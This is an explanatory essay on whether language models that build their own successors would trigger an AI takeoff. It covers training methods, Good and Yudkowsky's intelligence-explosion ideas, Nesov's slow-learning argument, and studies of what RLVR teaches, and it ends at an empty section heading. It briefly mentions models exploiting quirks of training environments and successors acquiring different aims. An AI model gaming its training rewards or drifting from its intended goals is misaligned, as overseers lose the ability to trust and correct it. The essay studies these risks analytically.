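# Slow-learning recursive self-improvement: language models that build their own successors

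## How language models learn, and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes a better AI system, which then takes over the work of making the next one. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and for much of that time they pictured a program that rewrites itself and far surpasses human intelligence within weeks or hours. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which get most of their ability from training, a slower and more expensive process. Vladimir Nesov, in comments on the forum LessWrong, has proposed that such models could still build their own successors, with each new skill arriving only once the next model has finished training. Whether this is plausible depends on what training does to a model and how much of the older picture still applies.

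### Tokens, weights and pretraining

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. It handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again. Repeating these steps produces essays, proofs and computer programs.

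The numbers that turn the input text into probabilities are the model's weights. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, starts from a public model with 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active at a time. A model's weights start out random, and pretraining sets them. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after every batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Good prediction requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, so all of these end up in the weights, though not in any place where a person could look them up.

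Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Post-training turns it into a usable product. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook of failed and repaired training runs, distinguishes three post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, a second, trained model scores its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an ordinary program scores them. Developers combine and repeat these methods. Chang and colleagues ran eight stages in a row, and the first, fine-tuning on nine million examples, used 512 processors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the leading commercial models as products of many such rounds.

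### One coding task, from prompt to changed weights

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores a model's answers with a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the second model with a function that checks answers, and keeps the rest of the procedure. The function compares a mathematical answer with a known solution, and runs tests on code.

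Suppose a software project contains a function that counts the days between two dates but miscounts in leap years. To turn this bug into training material, someone must supply a task (a description of the bug), an environment (a sealed-off copy of the project in which the model can open files, edit them and run commands) and a grader (here, a set of tests that the repaired function must pass). The prompt contains the task. The model generates tokens, some of which form commands. The environment runs the commands and adds their output to the text, and the model continues from there until it submits a repair. *DéjàQ* (2026) formally treats every token as an action and the next state as the old text with that token added to the end.

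A grader then scores the repair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal one of about twenty lines. It copies the model's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or time runs out, so a nearly correct repair gets 0. The textbook warns that a production version needs a hardened sandbox and no network access. These precautions are sensible because the grader runs code that no person has read.

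A lone score of 1 says little, because the task might be trivial. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If three of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.375. In the simplest version of the calculation each passing attempt then counts as +0.625 and each failing one as −0.375. The algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the tokens in every attempt, and moves the weights so that the tokens of passing attempts become more likely and those of failing attempts less likely. *DéjàQ* states the goal as maximising the average, over attempts y at a task x, of

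r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the grade, 0 or 1, and π_θ is the model with its current weights θ. The D_KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without some limit on drift, training for one kind of reward can badly damage the model's general abilities.

This way of teaching is crude because the grade doesn't identify which step fixed the bug. In this basic form, training reinforces every token of a passing attempt equally, even the pointless ones. Useful habits, such as running the tests before submitting, stand out only because they appear in passing attempts across thousands of tasks. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the differences from the average are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Verma calls this advantage collapse. Chang and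 colleagues guarded against it by discarding the prompts that their model already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved.

The stage of the Amazon recipe that trained on programming problems raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 68.6 to 75.9. But every stage changes the same weights, so a later stage can undo an earlier gain. Another stage, which practiced software repair, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bugs, from 65.6 to 67.8. Two stages later, the finished model scored 65.6 again. A difference of about two points may be mostly noise, but Chang and colleagues warn that the order of their stages does not protect earlier gains.

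### What a model picks up without training

A model can also adapt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, while working on the date function, it may open a file that shows the project numbers months from zero. The file is then part of the text from which the model computes each later token, so the model's edits take the numbering into account. The same happens when a user shows a model three examples of an invented notation and it continues in that notation. The weights already contain general ways of using earlier text, and the text itself supplies the particulars.

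A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. It has a limited length, and the software discards it when the session ends. The next session begins with the same weights as before, so the model has to rediscover the numbering of the months. Developers partly make up for this by having the model keep notes in a file, which the software pastes into later prompts. Notes work well enough for facts, but the model has to reread them each time, and they take up room in the context. For a lesson to reach the weights, a person or program has to turn the session into training data and run another round of training. The division between weights and context loosely resembles the one psychologists draw between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, and fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with what is new.

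### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than this machinery. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces it to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and human intelligence "would be left far behind". His argument doesn't justify the step from "better" to "explosion". A machine might design a slightly better one at great expense, and that machine might then design a successor that improves on it by even less.

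In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) proposed a mechanism for Good's machine. He described a "seed AI", which its programmers build from the outset to understand and modify itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* emphasizes that the program repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. Yudkowsky contrasted this strong self-improvement, in which the products are used to improve the improver, with weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays constant while its products accumulate. His example of the weak kind is human culture, in which people have used knowledge to produce more knowledge for thousands of years while their brains hardly changed.

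In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that stores its memories using an algorithm X and is asked to devise a better one. This differs from other programming problems because, if the AI succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and attack the next problem with a better memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the effect to interest on a bond. Someone who spends the $10 of interest every year has received $30 after three years, which is linear growth, y = m·t. Someone who reinvests the interest gets growth in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt).

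Yudkowsky did not believe that such equations could describe a real AI, but he drew a rougher conclusion from them, that a process that feeds back into itself will either fizzle out or explode, with very little in between. One of his examples of fizzling out was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can process its own code and gain perhaps 50 per cent in speed, but only once. Another was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. It made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to improve explosively, over weeks or hours.

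One reader of the sequel, *Hard Takeoff*, pointed out that the growth rate m in dy/dt = m·y can be any number, so the equation sets no boundary between slow and fast. Yudkowsky answered a related complaint by arguing that the speeds people would consider moderate are a narrow band in a very wide range, so a self-improving AI would most likely be slower or faster than that. This reply is fair if nothing is known about what sets the pace, but much weaker if each improvement has to wait for something with a known duration.

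### Building a successor

A language model has to wait for each improvement in what its weights hold. The seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined has its ability in code it can read, and an edit takes effect as soon as the program restarts. A language model also has code, but that code is a fairly short description of how to arrange and train the weights, and the ability is in the weights. Researchers can make small, targeted changes to the weights, but nobody knows how to write a skill such as strong chess directly into billions of numbers. A model building a better model therefore has to do what its human developers did: gather data, write tasks and graders, run the training, and test the result. Verma gives two weeks on dozens of processors as typical for a training run in published work on RLVR, using a model with 32 billion weights, which is far smaller than the largest models.

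There are minor exceptions. For example, a model could write faster software for running itself and benefit at once, much as Yudkowsky's compiler does. It would then do the same things faster, but its weights would contain nothing new.

Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* anticipated much of this in 2008. This reader argued that the code of a working AI would probably be small and already well optimised, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections, too tangled for the AI to reorganise. It could still build a better next generation, "but the 'self' part might not work." Someone else objected that the word hardly matters, because an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it regards the result as itself. The objection is right about ability, since a line of ever better models is as consequential as one model that keeps getting better.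 But the two cases differ in timing and continuity. The old model keeps its weights and gains nothing from the new one's training, and the new model begins without the contexts in which its predecessor worked. The new model may also have different aims. The objector conceded that an AI that builds from scratch may find it harder to make sure the new system has the same goals.

### Takeoff, and three questions inside it

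A takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster than it was when people drove it. The explosion Yudkowsky expected would be a "hard" takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him at length in public in 2008, expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology helping people develop others.

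People who argue about takeoff tend to treat three questions as one: whether AI can build AI without people, how fast it does so, and how far it gets. Good assumes an answer to all three in his few sentences.

How much people are still needed depends on how much of the work AI does. Leading AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune, some apply the term whenever AI helps make better models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that for years developers have used one generation of models to help write the code that creates the next. In 2002, Yudkowsky had already described a stage between the two definitions,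 in which the AI has taken over a significant part of the work but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. AI could write a large share of the code at that stage.

The speed of recursive self-improvement depends on how much each round gains and how long it takes. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons but grows if it leads to 1.0006. How quickly the reaction grows also depends on the time between generations of neutrons. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in the same Associated Press article that self-improvement speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works so much faster than people. This is true of writing code and designing experiments, but faster work on those tasks does not by itself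 shorten a training run, whose length depends on the processors.

How far the process gets depends on whether improvements keep leading to further ones. In 2013, Yudkowsky restated Good's argument as a problem about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. Hanson objected in the 2008 debate that people and machines both pick the easy gains first, so later ones take more effort. Salvaggio adds a doubt specific to language models: RLVR makes them better at work that a program can check, such as code, but it does not follow that they improve at everything else needed to make a better AI.

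Whether a process needs people, how fast it runs and how far it gets are separate questions. Natural selection produced human brains without a designer, but took hundreds of millions of years. Eurisko changed its own rules, but soon stopped improving. A line of language models might need no people and take months over each generation, and it could still end up either at the ultraintelligent machine that Good described or well short of it.

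## The slow-learning argument, premise by premise

In what Nesov calls the usual story, people first build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. The AGI then improves itself, and a takeoff follows. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a long-running thread of short posts on LessWrong, describes a different order of events. Language models take over the building of language models, which gives them "general but slow learning", and no takeoff need follow. He worked this out in pieces, mostly during 2026 and often in reply to other people, and the pieces do not always agree. Put in order, they make an argument of six steps:

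1. Language models gain deep skills only through RLVR, during training.
2. Making the tasks, environments and graders for RLVR is routine work, which models can take over.
3. The process of building models can then learn new skills without people.
4. New deep skills still arrive only with a new model generation, meaning a model with newly trained weights.
5. Non-routine research takes many steps in sequence, each of which needs new deep skills.
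6. AI could therefore do all the research without speeding it up, and a takeoff has to wait for a faster way to learn.

### Where deep skills come from

A deep skill is a strong ability that takes long practice. Nesov's usual examples are playing chess as well as the best human players and becoming fluent in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. He argues that pretraining gives a model very wide knowledge but only a weak ability to handle what is new, and that RLVR gives it strong skills in the topics it has practiced. Within those topics a model can seem highly adaptable, because its stored skills help it handle unfamiliar details. Far enough outside them, its ability drops to roughly what pretraining provides. This would explain why a model can be excellent at one kind of problem and poor at another that looks no harder, an unevenness known as jaggedness. Nesov thinks people, by contrast,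 can often reason well about a subject in which they have little stored skill.

The delay in the argument comes from this premise. If a model could reach master level at chess by reading about the game in its context, or by adjusting its own weights while it works, thinking fast would mean learning fast, and nobody would have to wait for a successor.

It matters less whether a model's abilities come from RLVR in particular. One reader told Nesov that pretraining supplies the components of intelligence and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to combine them properly. Even if the reader is right, the delay remains, because pretraining also happens before release. The objection would weaken the plan for automation more, because a larger supply of RLVR tasks would add less to the next model than Nesov expects.

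### Routine and non-routine research

Nesov divides AI research and development (R&D) into two kinds. Routine R&D is the "plumbing" of preparing data and training models by known methods, including making RLVR tasks for whatever the next model should learn. Non-routine R&D, which he also calls frontier R&D, invents new methods. He distinguishes them by whether the worker has to acquire new deep skills along the way, rather than by difficulty, since routine R&D can be very hard and non-routine R&D is occasionally easy. Routine work uses a mostly fixed set of skills, so developers can train a model in them once, much as they train it to repair software. Someone who invents a new learning algorithm may first have to develop and master a theory that did not exist when the project began, and developers can't write practice tasks for a theory before anyone has thought of it.

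Suppose a model keeps making mistakes when it checks bridge designs. At present, employees notice the problem, commission bridge tasks and a grader for them, and include the results in the next training run. In the automated version, copies of the model record their own failures and turn them into tasks, while other copies test the graders and supervise the training. The next model then makes fewer mistakes on bridge designs. Nesov compares this process to the human computers of the 17th century, who did by hand what a better algorithm could do far more efficiently. It is a clumsy substitute for learning on the job, but it can be done on an enormous scale. He estimates that the computing power of 2026–2027 is enough for about a billion RLVR tasks, far more than people could write.

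Nesov expects models to manage this work because its results are mostly checkable. He describes building a new model as a project made up of verifiable tasks, if graders can use language models, and so as something RLVR can teach. In the essay *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports progress in some of the skills involved, such as replicating published results, combining machine-learning techniques to solve a technical problem, and optimising AI systems.

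If models cannot make good tasks and graders, the pace of progress will continue to depend on people. One of Nesov's readers thought this likely for most subjects. The reader argued that setting up an environment is a narrow skill for someone who already knows the subject, but that neither a model nor its developers can write a curriculum for a field in which they have no experience. They would also have trouble noticing when a student model had learned to exploit a quirk of the environment but could not do the real job.

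Nesov answered that posing a good puzzle takes less expertise than solving it. Someone working through a textbook notices confusions that they cannot yet resolve. A model could turn such confusions into tasks, and a successor trained on them would understand enough to pose harder ones. This might continue indefinitely, provided that a correct answer remains easier to recognise than to find. The condition holds well in programming and much of mathematics, but less obviously in fields where a wrong answer can look convincing for years. Nesov allows that automated RLVR may be limited in what it can teach at all, in which case AI that could run a whole civilisation might be 10 to 20 years away.

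If models can make the training tasks and run the training, the process of building models can itself learn. It finds a skill its models lack and trains them until they have it, without human involvement. Nesov calls this whole process an AGI, rather than any one model in it. He was already arguing for part of this when o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was new. "Evolution doesn't need to understand human minds to build them," he wrote, and he concluded that an AI able to start such a process might only need to be a competent engineer who tries things and keeps what works. Evolution is poor evidence about what the process would cost, though, since an AI company has to pay for its experiments.

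### Why a takeoff would have to wait

The claim that new skills arrive only with new generations is different from the claim that they come only from training. If a company retrained its model every night, new skills could still come only from training, but the delay would shrink to a day. Nesov's argument therefore also needs training to be slow, or at least slow to reach the models that do the research.

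How slow it is depends partly on what counts as a generation, which does not have to include new pretraining. Nesov infers from prices and knowledge cutoff dates that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 very likely came from the same pretraining run, and he describes more RLVR as the company's way of improving a model between such runs. If that is right, some new skills can arrive within months, and an automated company might shorten the interval further. In an older comment, Nesov considered a model that applies RLVR, or some lighter form of fine-tuning, to itself whenever it meets something it cannot do. That would remove most of the delay without any new learning algorithm. He has also argued that automating RLVR for use after deployment would be much harder than automating it inside a company that is training its next model, partly because a single job offers few examples to learn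 from. This seems plausible for an office assistant but less convincing for a company's own research models, because they work close to the training equipment and the company has a billion-dollar incentive to let them use it.

Even a long wait between generations would slow research very little if each generation learned everything it would need. A training run can cover thousands of skills at once. The delays add up only when skills have to be learned in sequence, because nobody can practice or even identify the next one before mastering the last. If an invention needs ten such skills and a generation takes six months, the invention takes at least five years, even if the thinking in between takes no time. It therefore hardly matters that models may generate text some 200 times as fast as a person. People would have to learn the same ten skills. If each skill takes them a year, the automated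 process is twice as fast as people, and if each takes them three months, it is half as fast. Nesov expects real research to include both kinds of case.

AI research probably doesn't have this shape. A commenter in Nesov's thread wrote that at the cutting edge "most things work on the first try" and that progress comes mostly from larger-scale engineering. Research like that contains few long chains of new skills, so fast workers would speed it up. Nesov's position allows for this, because he expects the easy discoveries to run out. A given amount of computing power makes a certain number of improvements easy to find. Automated researchers might find them in months instead of the years people would need, but would then have only the hard ones left until more computing power arrived.

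Mathematics is also a problem for his argument. By early 2026 he was citing open technical problems that language models had solved, and in the autumn Nesov listed "the math results" among the reasons why employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might be alarmed by their newest models. If those models worked with fixed weights, then some research that had defeated specialists did not require a new deep skill at any step. This doesn't refute the premise, which concerns inventions that take humanity an unpredictable number of years, but it does make that class of inventions smaller than it looked. Nobody can tell in advance whether a better way for AI to learn belongs to that class.

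Nesov concludes only that it is "somewhat likely" that automating research with current methods brings no speedup. He adds that much of today's pace comes from the rapid growth of computing power, which keeps making larger experiments possible, and that most of any present acceleration will disappear when this growth slows. Any remaining acceleration will then depend on the slow steps. This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If half of a job cannot go any faster, speeding up the other half can at most double the overall speed.

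A takeoff could still begin at any time, because the models might discover how to learn deep skills quickly. Nobody could schedule that discovery, and people watching language models steadily improve would get little warning of the takeoff. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that models able to automate everything within the current approach would probably also be good enough to find a way beyond it.

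### Prosaic and true self-improvement

Nesov calls the process "prosaic" because it produces better models with existing methods. The new model knows more and can do more, but it learned the same way as the old one. In the same post, Nesov writes that true recursive self-improvement "develops fundamentally new ways of implementing cognition". A reader who liked the label gave it a more technical meaning, in which the architecture (the arrangement of the model's computations), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the objective (the quantity that training tries to increase) all stay the same.

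Nesov is inconsistent about whether automating routine AI R&D counts as recursive self-improvement. Replying to Clark's essay of May 2026, he compared it to a "build system", the software that assembles a finished program from its parts. He said it was not proper self-improvement on its own, because it makes the work faster and more convenient but doesn't continue to improve the result by much. Yet in the post about the usual story, he says that automating the mundane parts of AI R&D achieves self-improvement "in the central sense of the word", because models then develop their successors automatically. Elsewhere he says a process must go far beyond modern civilisation to count as self-improvement, but still thinks automated routine R&D might qualify.

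The disagreement comes partly from what he is describing. A system that generates most of the RLVR tasks for a training run that people otherwise manage does much less than one that produces each successor from beginning to end. The rest comes from which test he applies. If the test is who does the work, a line of models that each build the next is the central case of recursive self-improvement, but if the test is what changes, it falls short as long as the learning method stays the same.

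Others in the field also disagree about what recursive self-improvement means. AI companies use a broad definition and a fully autonomous one. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, lists both in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), along with a third that requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The process Nesov describes meets the first two definitions but not the third. METR decided not to use the term in a technical sense and to concentrate on how strong the feedback is. This suits Nesov's argument well, because he argues that a loop can be complete and its feedback still weak.

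### Nesov's forecasts, and a reason for faster progress

In early 2026 Nesov put his median date for AGI or recursive self-improvement, which he did not yet forecast separately, at 2032–2033. He gave a 10 per cent chance for each year from 2027 to 2032, with the first 10 per cent also covering 2026, and lower yearly chances after that. If each figure is the chance in that period provided it has not happened before, the six periods give 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent by the end of 2032, which fits his median. The yearly chances fall because he assumed that each leading company's computing power would grow two- to fourfold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that researchers would take a few years to make the easy discoveries this growth allows. Most of the probability came from breakthroughs or unexpected effects of scale, and he said that picturing automated routine R&D more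 clearly had not made him expect AGI any sooner.

When Nesov later argued that automation might bring no speedup, he gave a 50 per cent chance of a takeoff starting by 2032–2033. The date is the same, but the event is more demanding, because it requires an AGI that learns faster than human researchers and greatly accelerates non-routine research. Prosaic self-improvement can come earlier. In autumn 2026, after OpenAI released Astra 6, he moved his estimate for its first prototypes about a year earlier, to 2027. These would mainly generate tasks, environments and graders to repair narrow weaknesses as people discover them in practice. He changed the estimate because Astra 6 seemed to him on the borderline of being able to learn any engineering-type skill. He is an experienced observer, but he calls this a "subjective milestone" and offers no measurement for it.

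The same post describes a second, slower route to a takeoff. If prosaic self-improvement works by 2027–2028, Nesov thinks AI could make an "industrial explosion" feasible in the late 2030s, with physical industry doubling every few months or years. The resulting computing power would very probably let AI find true self-improvement by brute force within another five to ten years. He thinks the more likely route is a breakthrough in continual learning, meaning lasting learning after deployment, which would need no more computing power than companies had in 2026.

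Nesov reports that Clark puts a 60 per cent chance on AI being able to do routine R&D and contribute substantial new ideas by the end of 2028. Nesov doubts that even these abilities together would start true self-improvement, since human researchers have long had both and have not started it.

Some of Nesov's writing suggests much faster progress. In another 2026 comment, he expected that once an AI no longer depended on people, it would quickly produce "a hoard of conceptual inventions", something like a scientific literature that grows much faster than the human one. He thought these inventions would overcome whatever still held AI back. He treated slow progress there as only a remaining possibility, whereas it is the baseline in the post about the usual story.

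Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much a model gains from reading about an invention without practicing it. A model can use a better way to filter training data as soon as it has read the description. But if deep skills come only from training, a model might be able to quote the theorems of a new branch of mathematics and still use them badly. Making the inventions may also take practice. Nesov has suggested that a conceptual advance could require many rounds in which models pose new tasks, train on them, and only then see what to ask next. At six months a round, inventions would accumulate slowly, but the slow period would end once one of them was a faster way to learn.

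## Do models learn deep skills only during training

Nesov's argument includes a wait for a new generation because he claims that a released model cannot acquire a deep skill by reading or thinking. He explains this claim with two terms from psychology that fit people better than they fit language models.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms fluid and crystallised intelligence in 1943. In his theory, people rely mostly on fluid intelligence to work out the rule behind a row of unfamiliar symbols, and on crystallised intelligence to remember that 7 times 8 is 56. Cattell thought that crystallised intelligence grows as people apply their fluid intelligence to school and experience. Because people have limited time to study, the two tend to go together, so we can reasonably guess that someone who knows a lot of medicine also reasons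 well. That guess is less safe for a language model, which has read far more than any person could and may know the textbooks without being able to think through an unusual case.

In Nesov's version, RLVR gives a model crystallised skill that looks fluid in use. A model trained on thousands of software repairs, for example, can deal sensibly with a bug unlike any it has seen, and Nesov considers this ability real. But the model has only the weak fluid intelligence it got from pretraining when a topic is far enough from what it practiced. If so, its jaggedness mostly reflects what its developers chose to train.

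If models learn deep skills only during training, their ability should fall as problems become less familiar, even when the rules stay the same. A full explanation of new rules should also help a model much less than practice with the rules.

### Familiar and unfamiliar chess

Chess is a good way to test the first prediction because the rules are the same in every position, while some positions are far more familiar than others. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked language models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third came from well-known openings, a third came from games that began with ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces scattered at random on the board. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of the opening positions, 8.2 per cent of the positions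 from random-start games and 51.6 per cent of the scattered positions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 per cent. GPT-5's legal moves in the scattered positions were on average no better than random legal moves.

All three models had run with little or no reasoning. Raising GPT-5's reasoning to a moderate setting cut its average loss per move in the scattered positions by 65 per cent, but the loss was still about three pawns, compared with about an eighth of a pawn in the openings.

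Scattered positions may also be inherently harder, and no people took the test for comparison. At least a third of Claude's failures on these positions must have been badly formatted answers, which Pleiss and colleagues counted as illegal moves. Gemini made very few formatting errors, so they distort its figures less. Newer models have since replaced all three. The pattern fits Nesov's account, but RLVR need not be the cause, because a model that had only read a lot of opening theory in pretraining would show the same pattern.

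In the same study, however, Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, lost on average only about half a pawn per move in the scattered positions. Leela searches ahead and has the rules built in, so the comparison with a language model is not quite fair. Still, the result suggests that a sufficiently deep skill can work in positions very different from those in which it developed.

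A much smaller model shows how narrow a trained skill can be. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model of 25 million weights only on chess positions and their best moves, mostly from puzzles. It found a correct move in 85 per cent of checkmate puzzles, while ChessGPT, a chess-trained language model over a hundred times larger, found one in 28 per cent. But when Tang trained the same design on positions from complete games, it found a correct move in only 2 per cent of the puzzle positions and a legal one in 28 per cent. That version had seen about 55,000 positions instead of 13.4 million, so it may have had too little practice. The successful version learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Solving beginners' puzzles is hardly a deep skill, but the result is a reason to doubt that only RLVR can produce one.

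### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability or brings it out

RLVR may also add less than Nesov supposes. An ordinary test score does not distinguish a model that cannot solve a problem from one that seldom does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

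1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The starting models were base models in mathematics, but already had some post-training in the other two areas. The RLVR versions did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RLVR version when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's reasoning by hand for one set of the hardest problems it ever solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

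Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the RLVR model's answers, and found that they were among the answers the base model was already likely to give. This evidence is weak because it covers only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, but doesn't expand the set of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning did expand that set.

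This supports the objection that pretraining supplies the abilities and RLVR only arranges them. But learning a deep skill may mostly mean making a rare success reliable. A chess player who finds the right move once in 256 tries is not a master, and nobody tells the player during a game which try was right. Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Even if the base model could already produce every solution occasionally, it would still need training to produce them reliably.

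*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion itself, arguing that falling pass@256 scores are a side effect of training too long on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight practice attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, most of the training schedule had little other effect. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

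When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, although a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of these gains may not reflect new ability. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, so the base model could probably already solve some of them occasionally.

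Studies of what changes inside the models are divided too. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the gains to changes in which outputs a model prefers, because its internal representations of arithmetic errors change little. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Both findings can be true, since a model could develop new features while still representing errors in the same way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats keeping rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate tasks for training, and assigns ordinary RLVR only the task of making common solutions reliable.

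Discovery is difficult because a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), this is why ordinary RLVR tends to stay within the base model's range. In the most convincing case of a newly created skill, the researchers had to work around this problem.

### Learning an invented language

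In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colours on a tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. The prompt explained the language in full and included an example, but using the language well requires ways of thinking that ordinary programming does not teach. The task therefore resembles becoming fluent in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, though on a smaller scale.

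Qwen3-4B, a public model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR did not help, because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a factory passed. After about 100 training steps, they went back to scoring only complete solutions. For another 450 steps, the model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved all the test puzzles, which it had not practiced. With 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, those 450 steps took about 350,000 attempts.

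This is good evidence for Nesov's second prediction, because the model had the complete rules in its context from the start but could not use them until it had practiced. It is also evidence against the strong form of the elicitation view, since the model failed 128 times and then mastered the task completely, which is hard to describe as better arranging a skill it already had. But the method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model produced no complete solutions even with partial credit.

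How much practice a model needs also depends on how capable it is. On the medium-difficulty puzzles, GPT-5 had some success from the written rules alone, while the other models that Sun and colleagues tested stayed close to zero. None could solve the hard puzzles. A stronger model can therefore learn from reading what a weaker one would need training to learn, and the skills that require training change with each generation.

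### How far a trained skill carries

If RLVR teaches skills that transfer far beyond the training tasks, a model needs fewer new generations. Sun and colleagues tested for such transfer with a different kind of problem. They trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers, using 1,000 easy problems from each of six types. On new problems of the same difficulty, the model succeeded 70–85 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 50–75 per cent one level up, 15–50 per cent at the next level, and below 10 per cent at the hardest.

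The model did better at combining skills. It solved 60–70 per cent of problems that joined two types it had practiced only separately, such as those with a container that both rotates and moves, up from almost none before training. But it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as recognising a starting position from which a ball repeats the same path forever.

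Nesov expects this decline with distance. The success with combinations supports the other side more, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A model trained on 1,000 skills that combine freely would be prepared for almost half a million pairs, and it could make an invention that needed only a new combination of known skills without waiting for the next model to be trained. It is unclear how often skills combine so freely. Sun and colleagues attribute their result to how easily pieces of simulation code can be joined, and an earlier test in mathematics, by several of the same researchers, found much weaker effects. The decline and the success with combinations also both come from a single small model, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the largest models.

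### Learning by reading

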